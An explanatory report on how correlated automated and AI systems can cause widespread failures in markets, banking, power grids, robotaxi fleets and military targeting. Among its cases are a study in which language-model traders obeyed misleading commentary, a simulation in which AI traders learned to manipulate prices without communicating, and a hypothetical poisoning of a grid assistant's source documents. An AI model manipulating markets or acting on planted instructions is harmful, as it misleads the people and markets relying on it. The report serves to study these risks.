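In a financial market, a shared error can grow after it occurs because every sale moves the price that all the other traders face. Water utilities, by contrast, can all make the same mistake at once without making it worse for one another. Banks face a slower version of the market problem because many of them buy lending, fraud-detection and customer-service systems from the same few suppliers.

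### How similar decisions become a crash

A crash can start when many traders respond to the same signal by selling shares at once, which lowers the price. The fall stops if buyers decide the shares are cheap, but continues if the falling price forces holders who have borrowed money to sell more.

Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $400 million to buy $500 million of shares. Its lender lets it hold shares worth no more than five times its own money. If the shares fall by 4%, they are worth $480 million, and the $20 million loss reduces the fund's own money to $80 million. The fund may now hold only $400 million of shares, so it has to sell $80 million of them.

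If ten such funds own the same shares, each 1% fall forces them to sell about $200 million. When there are plenty of buyers, sales of that size might lower the price by another 0.5%. Each round of forced selling is then half as large as the last, and an initial 4% fall grows to about 8%. If half the buyers leave and the same sales lower the price by 1%, each round is as large as the one before. The selling then stops only when new buyers arrive or the funds have nothing left to sell.

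### Three accidents with older automation

In August 2007, US hedge funds that picked shares by statistical rules suffered heavy losses over three days, even though the share market rose on the first two. The funds kept their holdings secret, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated a simple strategy of the same kind, which bought shares that had recently done badly and bet against those that had recently done well. It lost 6.85% in three days, or about a quarter of the investors' money with the amount of borrowing Khandani and Lo considered typical. The strategy regained most of the loss on the fourth day, but any fund that had already sold its holdings missed the recovery.

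Khandani and Lo suspected that one large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. This would have moved prices against every fund with similar holdings and forced some of them to sell too. On this account, no program malfunctioned. The funds had developed their strategies separately but ended up with much the same positions.

The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 depended more on how different programs interacted. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The company set its program to target sales equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

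High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. Share indexes that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. The crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, as Ross, So and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*.

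Many automated traders also withdrew from the market for individual shares, and some shares sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The fall in the futures market ended after trading paused automatically for five seconds. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to charges that included placing large fake orders that day, so part of the trigger may have been deliberate. The programs' responses to one another still made the fall much worse.

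On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a single faulty software deployment. The SEC found that a technician had copied new software to only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained an old function, unused for years, and the new software reused the setting that activated that function. As a result, the eighth server kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling just 212 customer orders.

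Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight but left the wider market largely intact, because the fault was in one firm's software. A similar fault in a product that many brokers used could affect all of them on the same morning.

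### What AI traders do with the same information

Ross, Lo and colleagues tested whether language models would produce similar patterns. They divided each trading decision into two parts. If a share is worth $120 and sells for $100, one part of a trader's purchase responds to the $20 gap and pushes the price towards its true value. The rest responds to other things, such as a recent trend, an analyst's opinion or a shortage of cash. Like the errors of any group of systems, these other responses cancel out fully across many traders only if they are uncorrelated.

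The researchers gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the price gap, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario, removed the part of each model's decisions that the gap explained, and compared the remainders across all 21 pairs of models. The remainders matched more closely when the two models scored higher on general tests. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging any number of such models could not cut the variance of the remainders by much more than half, which is about the reduction from averaging two independent traders.

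The finding about companies is weak because the panel had at most two models from any one company, so no more than three of the 21 pairs shared a developer. However, Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that those from the same company were more alike. The link with capability is stronger, though it too comes from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. Not all the remainders are mistakes, since several models might sensibly buy less after reading the same bad report.

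The researchers then simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. Each simulation mixed copies of one AI model with "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The AI traders saw a slightly imprecise estimate of the true value. Tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value, fell steadily as AI traders replaced noise traders.

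With only AI traders in the market, the remaining price error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but corrected prices the least, because it placed smaller orders in response to the same gap.

In another experiment, every AI trader received eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the comments were generic and mixed, the AI traders still improved prices. In the other version, the traders read in all eight comments that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and that they should use a lower figure. Tracking error then rose with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times its level in a market with only noise traders.

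When the true value rose to 120, a trader who followed the commentary would have estimated it at only about 92 to 96. With the price still near 100, that trader would have sold an underpriced asset. The AI traders' orders all pushed the price in the right direction when the commentary was mixed, but when it was misleading, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did. Noise traders did less damage because their errors cancelled out.

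The commentary in this experiment was extreme because it was unanimous and lasted for the whole simulation. It also included an instruction, so the experiment partly measured obedience. False reports in real markets tend to be shorter-lived. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US share prices fell by about 1% before recovering within minutes. The experiment also had only three runs of each version per setting.

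The simulated market left out much of what makes real crashes severe. No lender forced anyone to sell, and the market maker (a trader who offers both to buy and to sell) never withdrew. Adding forced sales and withdrawals could make the falls worse, while human traders looking for bargains could limit them. The simulations also didn't mix different AI models, which would help against false commentary only if some of the models rejected it.

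AI traders may also cause harm without any false information. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which AI programs gradually learned to manipulate prices without communicating, by responding to one another's trades.

### Trading halts

A trading halt gives people time to check the news, find faulty programs and decide whether to buy. US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, they close for the day. Falls of 7% triggered halts four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

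The market-wide trading halts in force in 2010 did not stop the Flash Crash because the market did not fall far enough to trigger them. Regulators have since added limits for individual shares. For most large US companies, trades must normally stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches a limit and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

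Halts can also cause trouble. Traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them on the evening of their fourth day, after they had closed the market less than half an hour into trading. On one day in August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard to price funds that hold many different shares.

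A halt would help with the problem in the Ross simulations if somebody corrected the false commentary during the pause. Otherwise, the AI traders would resume selling. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the further option of controls that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Regulators would need to know which orders came from AI systems if they wanted to stop only those.

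Firms also need their own controls. A US rule already required brokers to have checks that block erroneous orders before they reach an exchange, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. A limit on Knight's total position, enforced by separate software, could have stopped its losses within minutes, even if nobody understood the fault.

### How much financial firms rely on AI today

Few financial firms let modern AI systems trade on their own. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of 196 UK firms in October 2026, of which 105 answered detailed questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports these results for the smaller group:

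| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting human decisions | 80% |
| Acting within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting alone, with human approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

In a survey of firms, no more than 9% said they used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments, or planned to within a year. These results are self-reported and may not represent the whole industry. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网.

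These figures don't cover conventional trading algorithms, which have been common for decades. Breeden says trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. But if analysts at many firms ask similar models about the same company, they may get the same wrong answer, and their traders may then sell at the same time, even if a person approves every order.

Regulators' statements about modern AI have so far mostly been warnings. In a November 2025 presentation, Sibel Oezcan of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said AI adoption had increased but was "not yet transformational". The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the UK financial system, expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly" (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*).

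*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that by November the committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions to be limited. But the committee warned that agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each agent worked as intended. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control individual agents and groups of them. It also describes the UK financial system as resilient.

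In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund reported that funds using AI to choose investments replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year. Faster trading doesn't in itself show that the AI funds are more likely to sell at the same time.

Regulators may struggle to see such patterns forming. The FSB warned in October 2025 that limited data made market correlations and dependence on suppliers particularly hard to monitor, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). In Project Logos, the Bank of England and partners including the Bank for International Settlements are using simulated markets to study which features of AI agents lead them to trade alike.

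Some official warnings about AI concern a different danger, a collapse in AI companies' share prices that could hurt the investors and lenders who financed them. Such a collapse could happen even if the companies' models never made a mistake.

### Lending, fraud and customer service

If a whole country lost card payments and access to bank accounts for weeks, that would be a catastrophe as defined here, unlike a market crash that reverses the same afternoon. For most banks, dependence on shared suppliers is therefore a more serious concern than the speed of trading.

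In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems but 53% of those that firms rated highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the reported relationships with such suppliers. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances.

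A faulty lending model can do damage for a long time before anyone notices. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a bank that expands to a new group of customers. Its credit model still scores every application on time, and all technical monitors show normal service, but the scores become less and less accurate. Suppose the model predicts that 4% of the new borrowers will default and the true figure is 8%. The bank may make thousands of loans before enough borrowers miss payments to reveal the error. If its competitors use the same model, the banks may all discover their losses at about the same time and cut lending together.

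Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, without modern AI. Investors around the world relied on a few agencies to rate the safety of mortgage-backed securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that one of the agencies, Moody's, had used flawed and outdated models, and that 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Commercial pressure also contributed to the faulty ratings. The mistake spread widely because so many investors used the same ratings, and it did far more lasting harm than the Flash Crash.

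Fraud systems can fail much faster. If a bank handles 10 million legitimate payments a day and its fraud model wrongly blocks one in 1,000, 10,000 payments fail each day. If a bad update raises the rate to 5%, 500,000 fail. A customer can usually pay with a card from another bank, unless that bank has installed the same update.

Customer-facing AI could also speed up a bank run. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, mostly by electronic transfer. AI agents that manage people's savings could all react to a rumour within seconds, at any hour. Breeden notes that consumers have so far used agents mainly for recommendations and made the transactions themselves, which gives banks and regulators some time to respond.

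### Rules for critical suppliers

One bank can't fix a weakness at a supplier that serves the whole industry, and it may not know how many competitors depend on the same company. The European Union and the UK have therefore given financial regulators powers over important technology suppliers.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report serious incidents and keep track of their suppliers. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as technology under the act, so these duties cover it.

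DORA also lets European regulators designate suppliers as critical and supervise them directly. The regulators can demand information, inspect suppliers and recommend changes, and national authorities can make financial firms stop using a supplier that doesn't address the risks. In November 2025 the regulators published their first list of critical suppliers. The 19 companies on it included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but no company that mainly develops AI models.

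The UK's critical third parties regime works in a similar way, but the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate. The Bank of England and two other regulators published the rules in November 2024. Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained in April 2026 that the powers were "sitting unused", as The Star reports in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A Treasury minister told the committee that the government expected to make its first designation decisions that year.

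UK financial firms also have to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption they could accept, and show that they can stay within it. Firms usually express this as a length of time. Shelby argues that a time limit doesn't catch AI systems that keep running but give wrong answers. The faulty credit model, for example, would never breach a two-hour tolerance for outages, because it never stops. Shelby proposes that firms also decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as having failed.

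Direct supervision may make a faulty update less likely, but it doesn't reduce the number of banks that would receive one. Breeden has asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or arrangements that let one bank take over another's basic services. Either would cost money even in years without a failure, and a backup that ran the same AI model would make the same mistakes.

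## Power, transport and computing networks: failures that spread

Banks depend on electricity, transport and computing services, and failures in these can become widespread in two ways. A common cause, such as a faulty update, can make many systems fail at once. In a cascade, a failure in one service spreads to others that depend on it. Utilities can reduce the risk from a faulty update by installing updates on different days from one another or buying different products. To limit a cascade, they need spare capacity, stored supplies and switches that cut off the failing part.

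*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describes two ways AI can cause widespread failures. A compromised dataset, model or update can expose organisations that have nothing else in common. A wrong decision in one place can also spread through shared data and software, along routes that don't appear on a map of pipes and cables. The review is mainly about security and doesn't measure how often either happens. The best-documented large cases so far involve ordinary software, not AI.

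### A common cause: the CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon security program runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent one that made computers crash, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, less than 1% of the total, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

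CrowdStrike's own investigation found that the new type of file could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier tests and releases had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never needed to look it up. The July file was the first to require a particular value, and the program crashed when it tried to read the missing one. As with Bhatia's puzzle model, the tests had missed the fault because they never included the kind of input that triggered it. CrowdStrike had also sent the file to all its customers at once, and has since begun releasing such files in stages.

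After CrowdStrike withdrew the file, many computers that had already crashed kept crashing at every restart before they could download a correction. Staff often had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Repairing 8.5 million machines this way would take about 2.1 million hours of work, at 15 minutes each. CrowdStrike reported on July 29, ten days after the crash, that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

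Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It reported that a crew-tracking tool could not process the huge number of schedule changes that followed the shutdown, so recovery took much longer than repairing the computers.

An AI company that runs its model on its own servers could withdraw a bad version faster, because nobody would have to visit the customers' machines. But a bad version that kept running, like the bank's faulty credit model, could go unnoticed for much longer than a crash, which is obvious within minutes.

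### A cascade: the blackout of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working at 2:14 p.m., and the operators didn't realise for more than an hour. During that time, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and switched off. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Another major line switched off just before 4:06 p.m., and over the next seven minutes the blackout spread across parts of eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. According to the joint US-Canadian investigation, it affected an area with about 50 million people, and some parts of the United States had no power for four days.

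Like forced selling in a market, failures in a network tend to die out if each round is smaller than the last. If each failure causes m further failures on average, and m is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m).

If each failure directly causes an average of m others, a single initial failure leads to an average total of 2 failures when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, only the size of the network limits the average total. On a power grid, m rises when the lines are heavily loaded, because each has less spare capacity for power diverted from elsewhere. Losing a line can therefore start a blackout on a hot afternoon, even if losing the same line on a mild morning would cause no trouble.

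### Tight timing and missing substitutes

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called systems "tightly coupled" if each step follows quickly from the last and there is little slack to absorb a problem. A town with 12 hours of treated water in its tank can lose its pumps for 8 hours without anyone's tap running dry. A power grid has much less slack, because supply must match demand every second. By the time the 2003 blackout started to spread beyond Ohio, operators had only minutes to understand and stop it.

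The length of an outage also depends on how many places need the same repair crews and spare parts. If a pump fails in one town, a crew may arrive the next day. If the same model of pump fails in 100 towns at once, and five crews can each repair one a day, the last town waits 20 days. A common cause can therefore make an outage last longer as well as affect more places.

Backlogs can keep an outage going after engineers have repaired the original fault. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud computing service made one of its main databases unreachable for customers in a large US region. Amazon corrected it in less than three hours, but by then the software that manages its servers had so much delayed work that tasks timed out before finishing and had to be queued again. Engineers had to restrict new work and restart parts of the system, and full recovery came more than 14 hours after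 the outage began.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025

A similar backlog stopped robotaxis during a blackout in San Francisco. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In uncertain cases, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, then waits for the answer. The worker advises the car but does not steer it.

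The blackout began with a fire at a substation belonging to the power company PG&E, and nearly a third of the city lost electricity. PG&E put the start at 1:09 p.m. and the peak two hours later, Smart Cities Dive reports. In a filing to its California regulator, Waymo (2026) gives this account of the day:

- **From noon:** Some traffic lights went dark. For the first few hours, the cars crossed the affected intersections without notable problems.
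- **About 3 p.m.:** Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.:** Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited.
- **About 5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspended its taxi service and hurried to park the cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

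The cars could mostly do the driving. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the blackout area, and together they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says the count includes stops for ordinary traffic, so we can't tell from it how many cars were waiting at dark signals.

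People had to retrieve stalled robotaxis in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The agency also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure matches the number of stops, and many cars stopped more than once. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation where the blackout had started.

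City officials also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a March 2026 hearing. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. At the hearing, the company declined to say how many cars each assistant was responsible for or how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

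### How each car's caution stopped the fleet

Requesting help is a sensible rule for a single car, because a short wait does little harm and entering an intersection at the wrong moment could kill someone. The rule also works for a large fleet as long as the requests are spread out over time. During the blackout, many cars sent requests to the same small team at once, and waiting times grew when requests arrived faster than the team could answer them.

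The stopped cars then held up other traffic. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that images from that evening show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone may have to free one car before the next can move, which is difficult if the company handles each car's request separately. Before Waymo had explained the delays, Smith also suggested that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could make waiting times spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

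The blackout therefore combined a common cause with a cascade. The power cut made cars across the affected area uncertain, and the resulting traffic jams and queue of requests disrupted vehicles that had no difficulty with the signals. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account mostly supports this, although the cars' software generated the requests. The company had introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, when the fleet was small and the rule was safe. The rule became hazardous as the fleet grew, and Waymo acknowledged that it needed to adapt the rule to the fleet's current size.

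It is less clear how much lost phone service contributed. Axios reported that the blackout had knocked out cellular networks, and several experts suspected that the cars couldn't reach the remote workers. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that Waymo said at the time that lost connectivity had delayed some confirmations. In a later filing, Waymo blamed the volume of requests and didn't mention connectivity. The cause matters for the fix because hiring more remote workers would not help cars that can't contact them. An earthquake could cut off power and phone service together.

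Much simpler automatic systems can also cause a wider problem when many of them protect their own equipment at the same time. In July 2024, a faulty power line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in less than a minute and a half. Dozens of data centres switched to backup power to protect their equipment, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. That raised the voltage, and grid operators had to bring it back down. Each data centre's protection had worked as intended, but the operators had not planned for so many data centres to switch together.

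### Waymo's repairs and later tests

By the end of January 2026, Waymo could mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and reduces their requests for help. In a large blackout, this is more useful than a modest increase in staff, but it relies on Waymo learning about the blackout in time and being able to tell the cars. Waymo had also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so staff can respond before a long queue forms.

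Two later events also strained the fleet, but the reported problems were not caused by unlit traffic signals. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's holiday celebrations. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, describes a series of incidents in the city, most famously that day, in which cars stalled, ran out of battery and needed towing. The mayor then asked California for statewide robotaxi standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

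Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams on November 18 because they could not get through flooded streets. The company acted earlier this time. By its own account, it followed the storm as it approached and had already taken some cars off the road when it stopped service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. That suggests better emergency planning, but it is not evidence that the repair for dark signals would work in another large blackout.

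State regulators have examined only part of the problem. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan that Waymo needed to expand. Before the approval, the commission's staff asked Waymo for its procedures in major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December blackout. The staff ruled that this objection was outside the scope of their review because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

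### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of outages led many people to suspect that AI was the cause. Microsoft's email and office services failed for nearly 24 hours, though accounts differ on whether the outage started on November 11 or 12. On November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States. JPMorgan Chase's banking systems failed for several hours on November 16, and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) broke down at about the same time.

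The US government said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals or other hostile actors had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). A separate cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system that month. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collected the organisations' own explanations, none of which blamed AI. The clearest claim of a connection came from Senator Mark Warner's office, which linked the NSA and bank outages to botched repairs of security flaws that AI had found (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *AI is driving a wave of system patches*).

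| Outage | Explanation from the organisation | Reported connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A software bug introduced in July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity | Microsoft ruled out AI agents |
| FAA | A flood of data upset old equipment, for reasons still under investigation | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Warner's office blamed a botched security patch |
| NSA | None quoted in these reports | Warner's office and the director of national intelligence blamed rushed patching |

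The three accounts of the Chase outage could all be true. An FBI official traced it to software that the bank had released earlier that day, and a security patch is a software release that can contain a bug. But Chase had not publicly confirmed that the release was a patch for a flaw found by AI.

Two of the outages also appear to have spread from one system to another. The FAA reported that the flood of data disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of its 22 regional control centres. Customers of other banks reported delays in transactions involving Chase. Each of these cascades occurred within a single outage, which is compatible with the government's finding that the outages were unrelated.

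Other explanations remain conjecture. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that he believed AI was responsible, citing a contact in the technology industry whom he would not name. The contact theorized that programs that write and repair their own code could overwhelm slower systems. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents unrelated and said there was a 98% chance they were not a cyberattack. The AI critic Gary Marcus shared the contact's suspicion and doubted that the companies had been fully open, but neither offered direct evidence. Marcus suggested that outside researchers might be able to investigate using public logs.

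### Why rushed patching is an indirect effect

If Warner's office is right, AI contributed to the outages because it was good at finding real security flaws and found them faster than people could safely repair them. The failure was in testing and installing the repairs. These were not brittle failures of AI in control of infrastructure, because no AI model was running the bank's payments or the NSA's communications and making a mistake on an unfamiliar input.

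Installing more patches could cause more outages even if the quality of the patches stayed the same. If each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installs 10 a month can expect an outage about every eight years. At 1,000 a month, it can expect one every month. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to work on flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

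Uneven competence may still play a part. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini that AI can find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else the repair will break. The person who approves the patch, he said, "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". His account of how such an outage could happen is plausible, but he was not reporting the results of an investigation.

Delaying patches is also dangerous, because attackers can use AI to find the same flaws. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems. In the meantime, they can lower the risk from faulty patches by installing each one on a few machines first and keeping a quick way to undo it.

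### What AI controls in power, water and industry

The computers that open valves, switch circuit breakers and run motors are called operational technology. An AI system can advise the people who use these computers, choose the computers' settings within fixed limits, or operate the equipment directly. Most public evidence from power and water companies is about using AI for advice and forecasting.

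The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California began installing a generative AI tool in late 2024 to help staff search technical documents. The tool doesn't operate the reactors. In 2025, California's grid operator prepared to test a program that analyses reports about equipment taken out of service for its staff. Grid operators also use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. A bad forecast can leave a grid short of power, but operators normally hold some generating capacity in reserve for such errors.

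AI systems directly control equipment in a few well-publicised cases. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres, within safety limits and with human operators able to take over. At a chemical plant in Japan, an AI system from the engineering company Yokogawa ran part of a distillation process for 35 days in early 2022. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted it permanently the following year. It operates valves that staff previously adjusted by hand, and the plant's conventional control system remains in place. Both AI systems are specialised for one process, unlike general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT.

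In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, made a similar distinction in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. According to this guidance, predictive machine-learning models typically run on computers close to the equipment, while large language models are more typical in business offices, where they may analyse data exported from the plant. The guidance adds that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology environments.

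The agencies also advise operators to keep a person responsible for important decisions, watch for changes that make a model less accurate, and maintain a way to run the plant if the AI fails. They recommend sending data out to an AI system instead of giving the system permanent access to the plant's controls. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it is unavailable. The guidance is not legally binding, and it doesn't include figures on how many operators follow it.

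As far as public evidence shows, then, the imagined case of a hundred water utilities letting one model set their disinfectant doses does not describe common practice in 2026. Of the cases here, robotaxis come closest, because a large fleet runs the same software and acts directly on a city's streets. In power and water, a mistake is more likely to reach the equipment through a person who accepts bad advice.

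Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a grid company's AI assistant reads manuals, incident reports and supplier notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a dangerous switching operation that looks like normal procedure. A tired, rushed operator accepts it, and other tools then reuse the same false information. An outdated manual could produce the same mistake without an attacker.

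There is little evidence about actual use. Most of it comes from companies that sell AI systems or have just installed them, and these companies have little reason to publicise failures. Announcements of pilot projects rarely reveal whether the system stayed in use or what it was allowed to change. Thapa and colleagues conclude that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative AI faster than they are improving their methods for checking it. They also warn of "shadow AI", AI that employees use without approval or any record, for example to troubleshoot equipment. A utility could truthfully report that no AI system has access to its pumps while one of its technicians enters settings that a public chatbot suggested.

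## Defense: wrong outputs under time pressure

In war, people may have only minutes to check an AI system's advice, and an opponent is trying to make that advice wrong. Armies hide tanks under netting, set out decoys and jam radar, so the inputs in battle differ from those in any test. The US military's main AI targeting platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence to help staff choose what to strike. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 data in which Maven was about 60% accurate, and less than 30% accurate in bad conditions, though later versions may do better.

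Mistakes in war can also go undiscovered for a long time. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but perhaps nobody will go back to a bombed building to find out who was inside. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, who thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. A long run without known errors may therefore reflect only a lack of checking.

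Reviewers have less time to check each target as target lists grow. If 20 reviewers were on duty at all times and split the targets among them, they would have an average of about 29 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, and less than 6 minutes at 5,000.

Both list sizes are realistic. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. The paper also cites a book that puts Maven's later pace at 5,000 targets in a single day.

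### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them with software and can fire with or without a person's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Unlike modern AI, the software followed rules written by engineers, but its crews faced the same problem of wrong outputs under time pressure.

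On March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the classification rules were based on such missiles worldwide and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado also didn't answer the Patriot's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a power failure on board. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of nearby air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, believing a missile was heading for them. Their training had covered how to recognise threats but not false alarms.

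On April 2, a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how the operating mode contributed to the launch. The system was set to fire automatically but could not because its launchers were on standby. When an apparent missile showed up on the radar, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Once they were ready, the system fired by itself.

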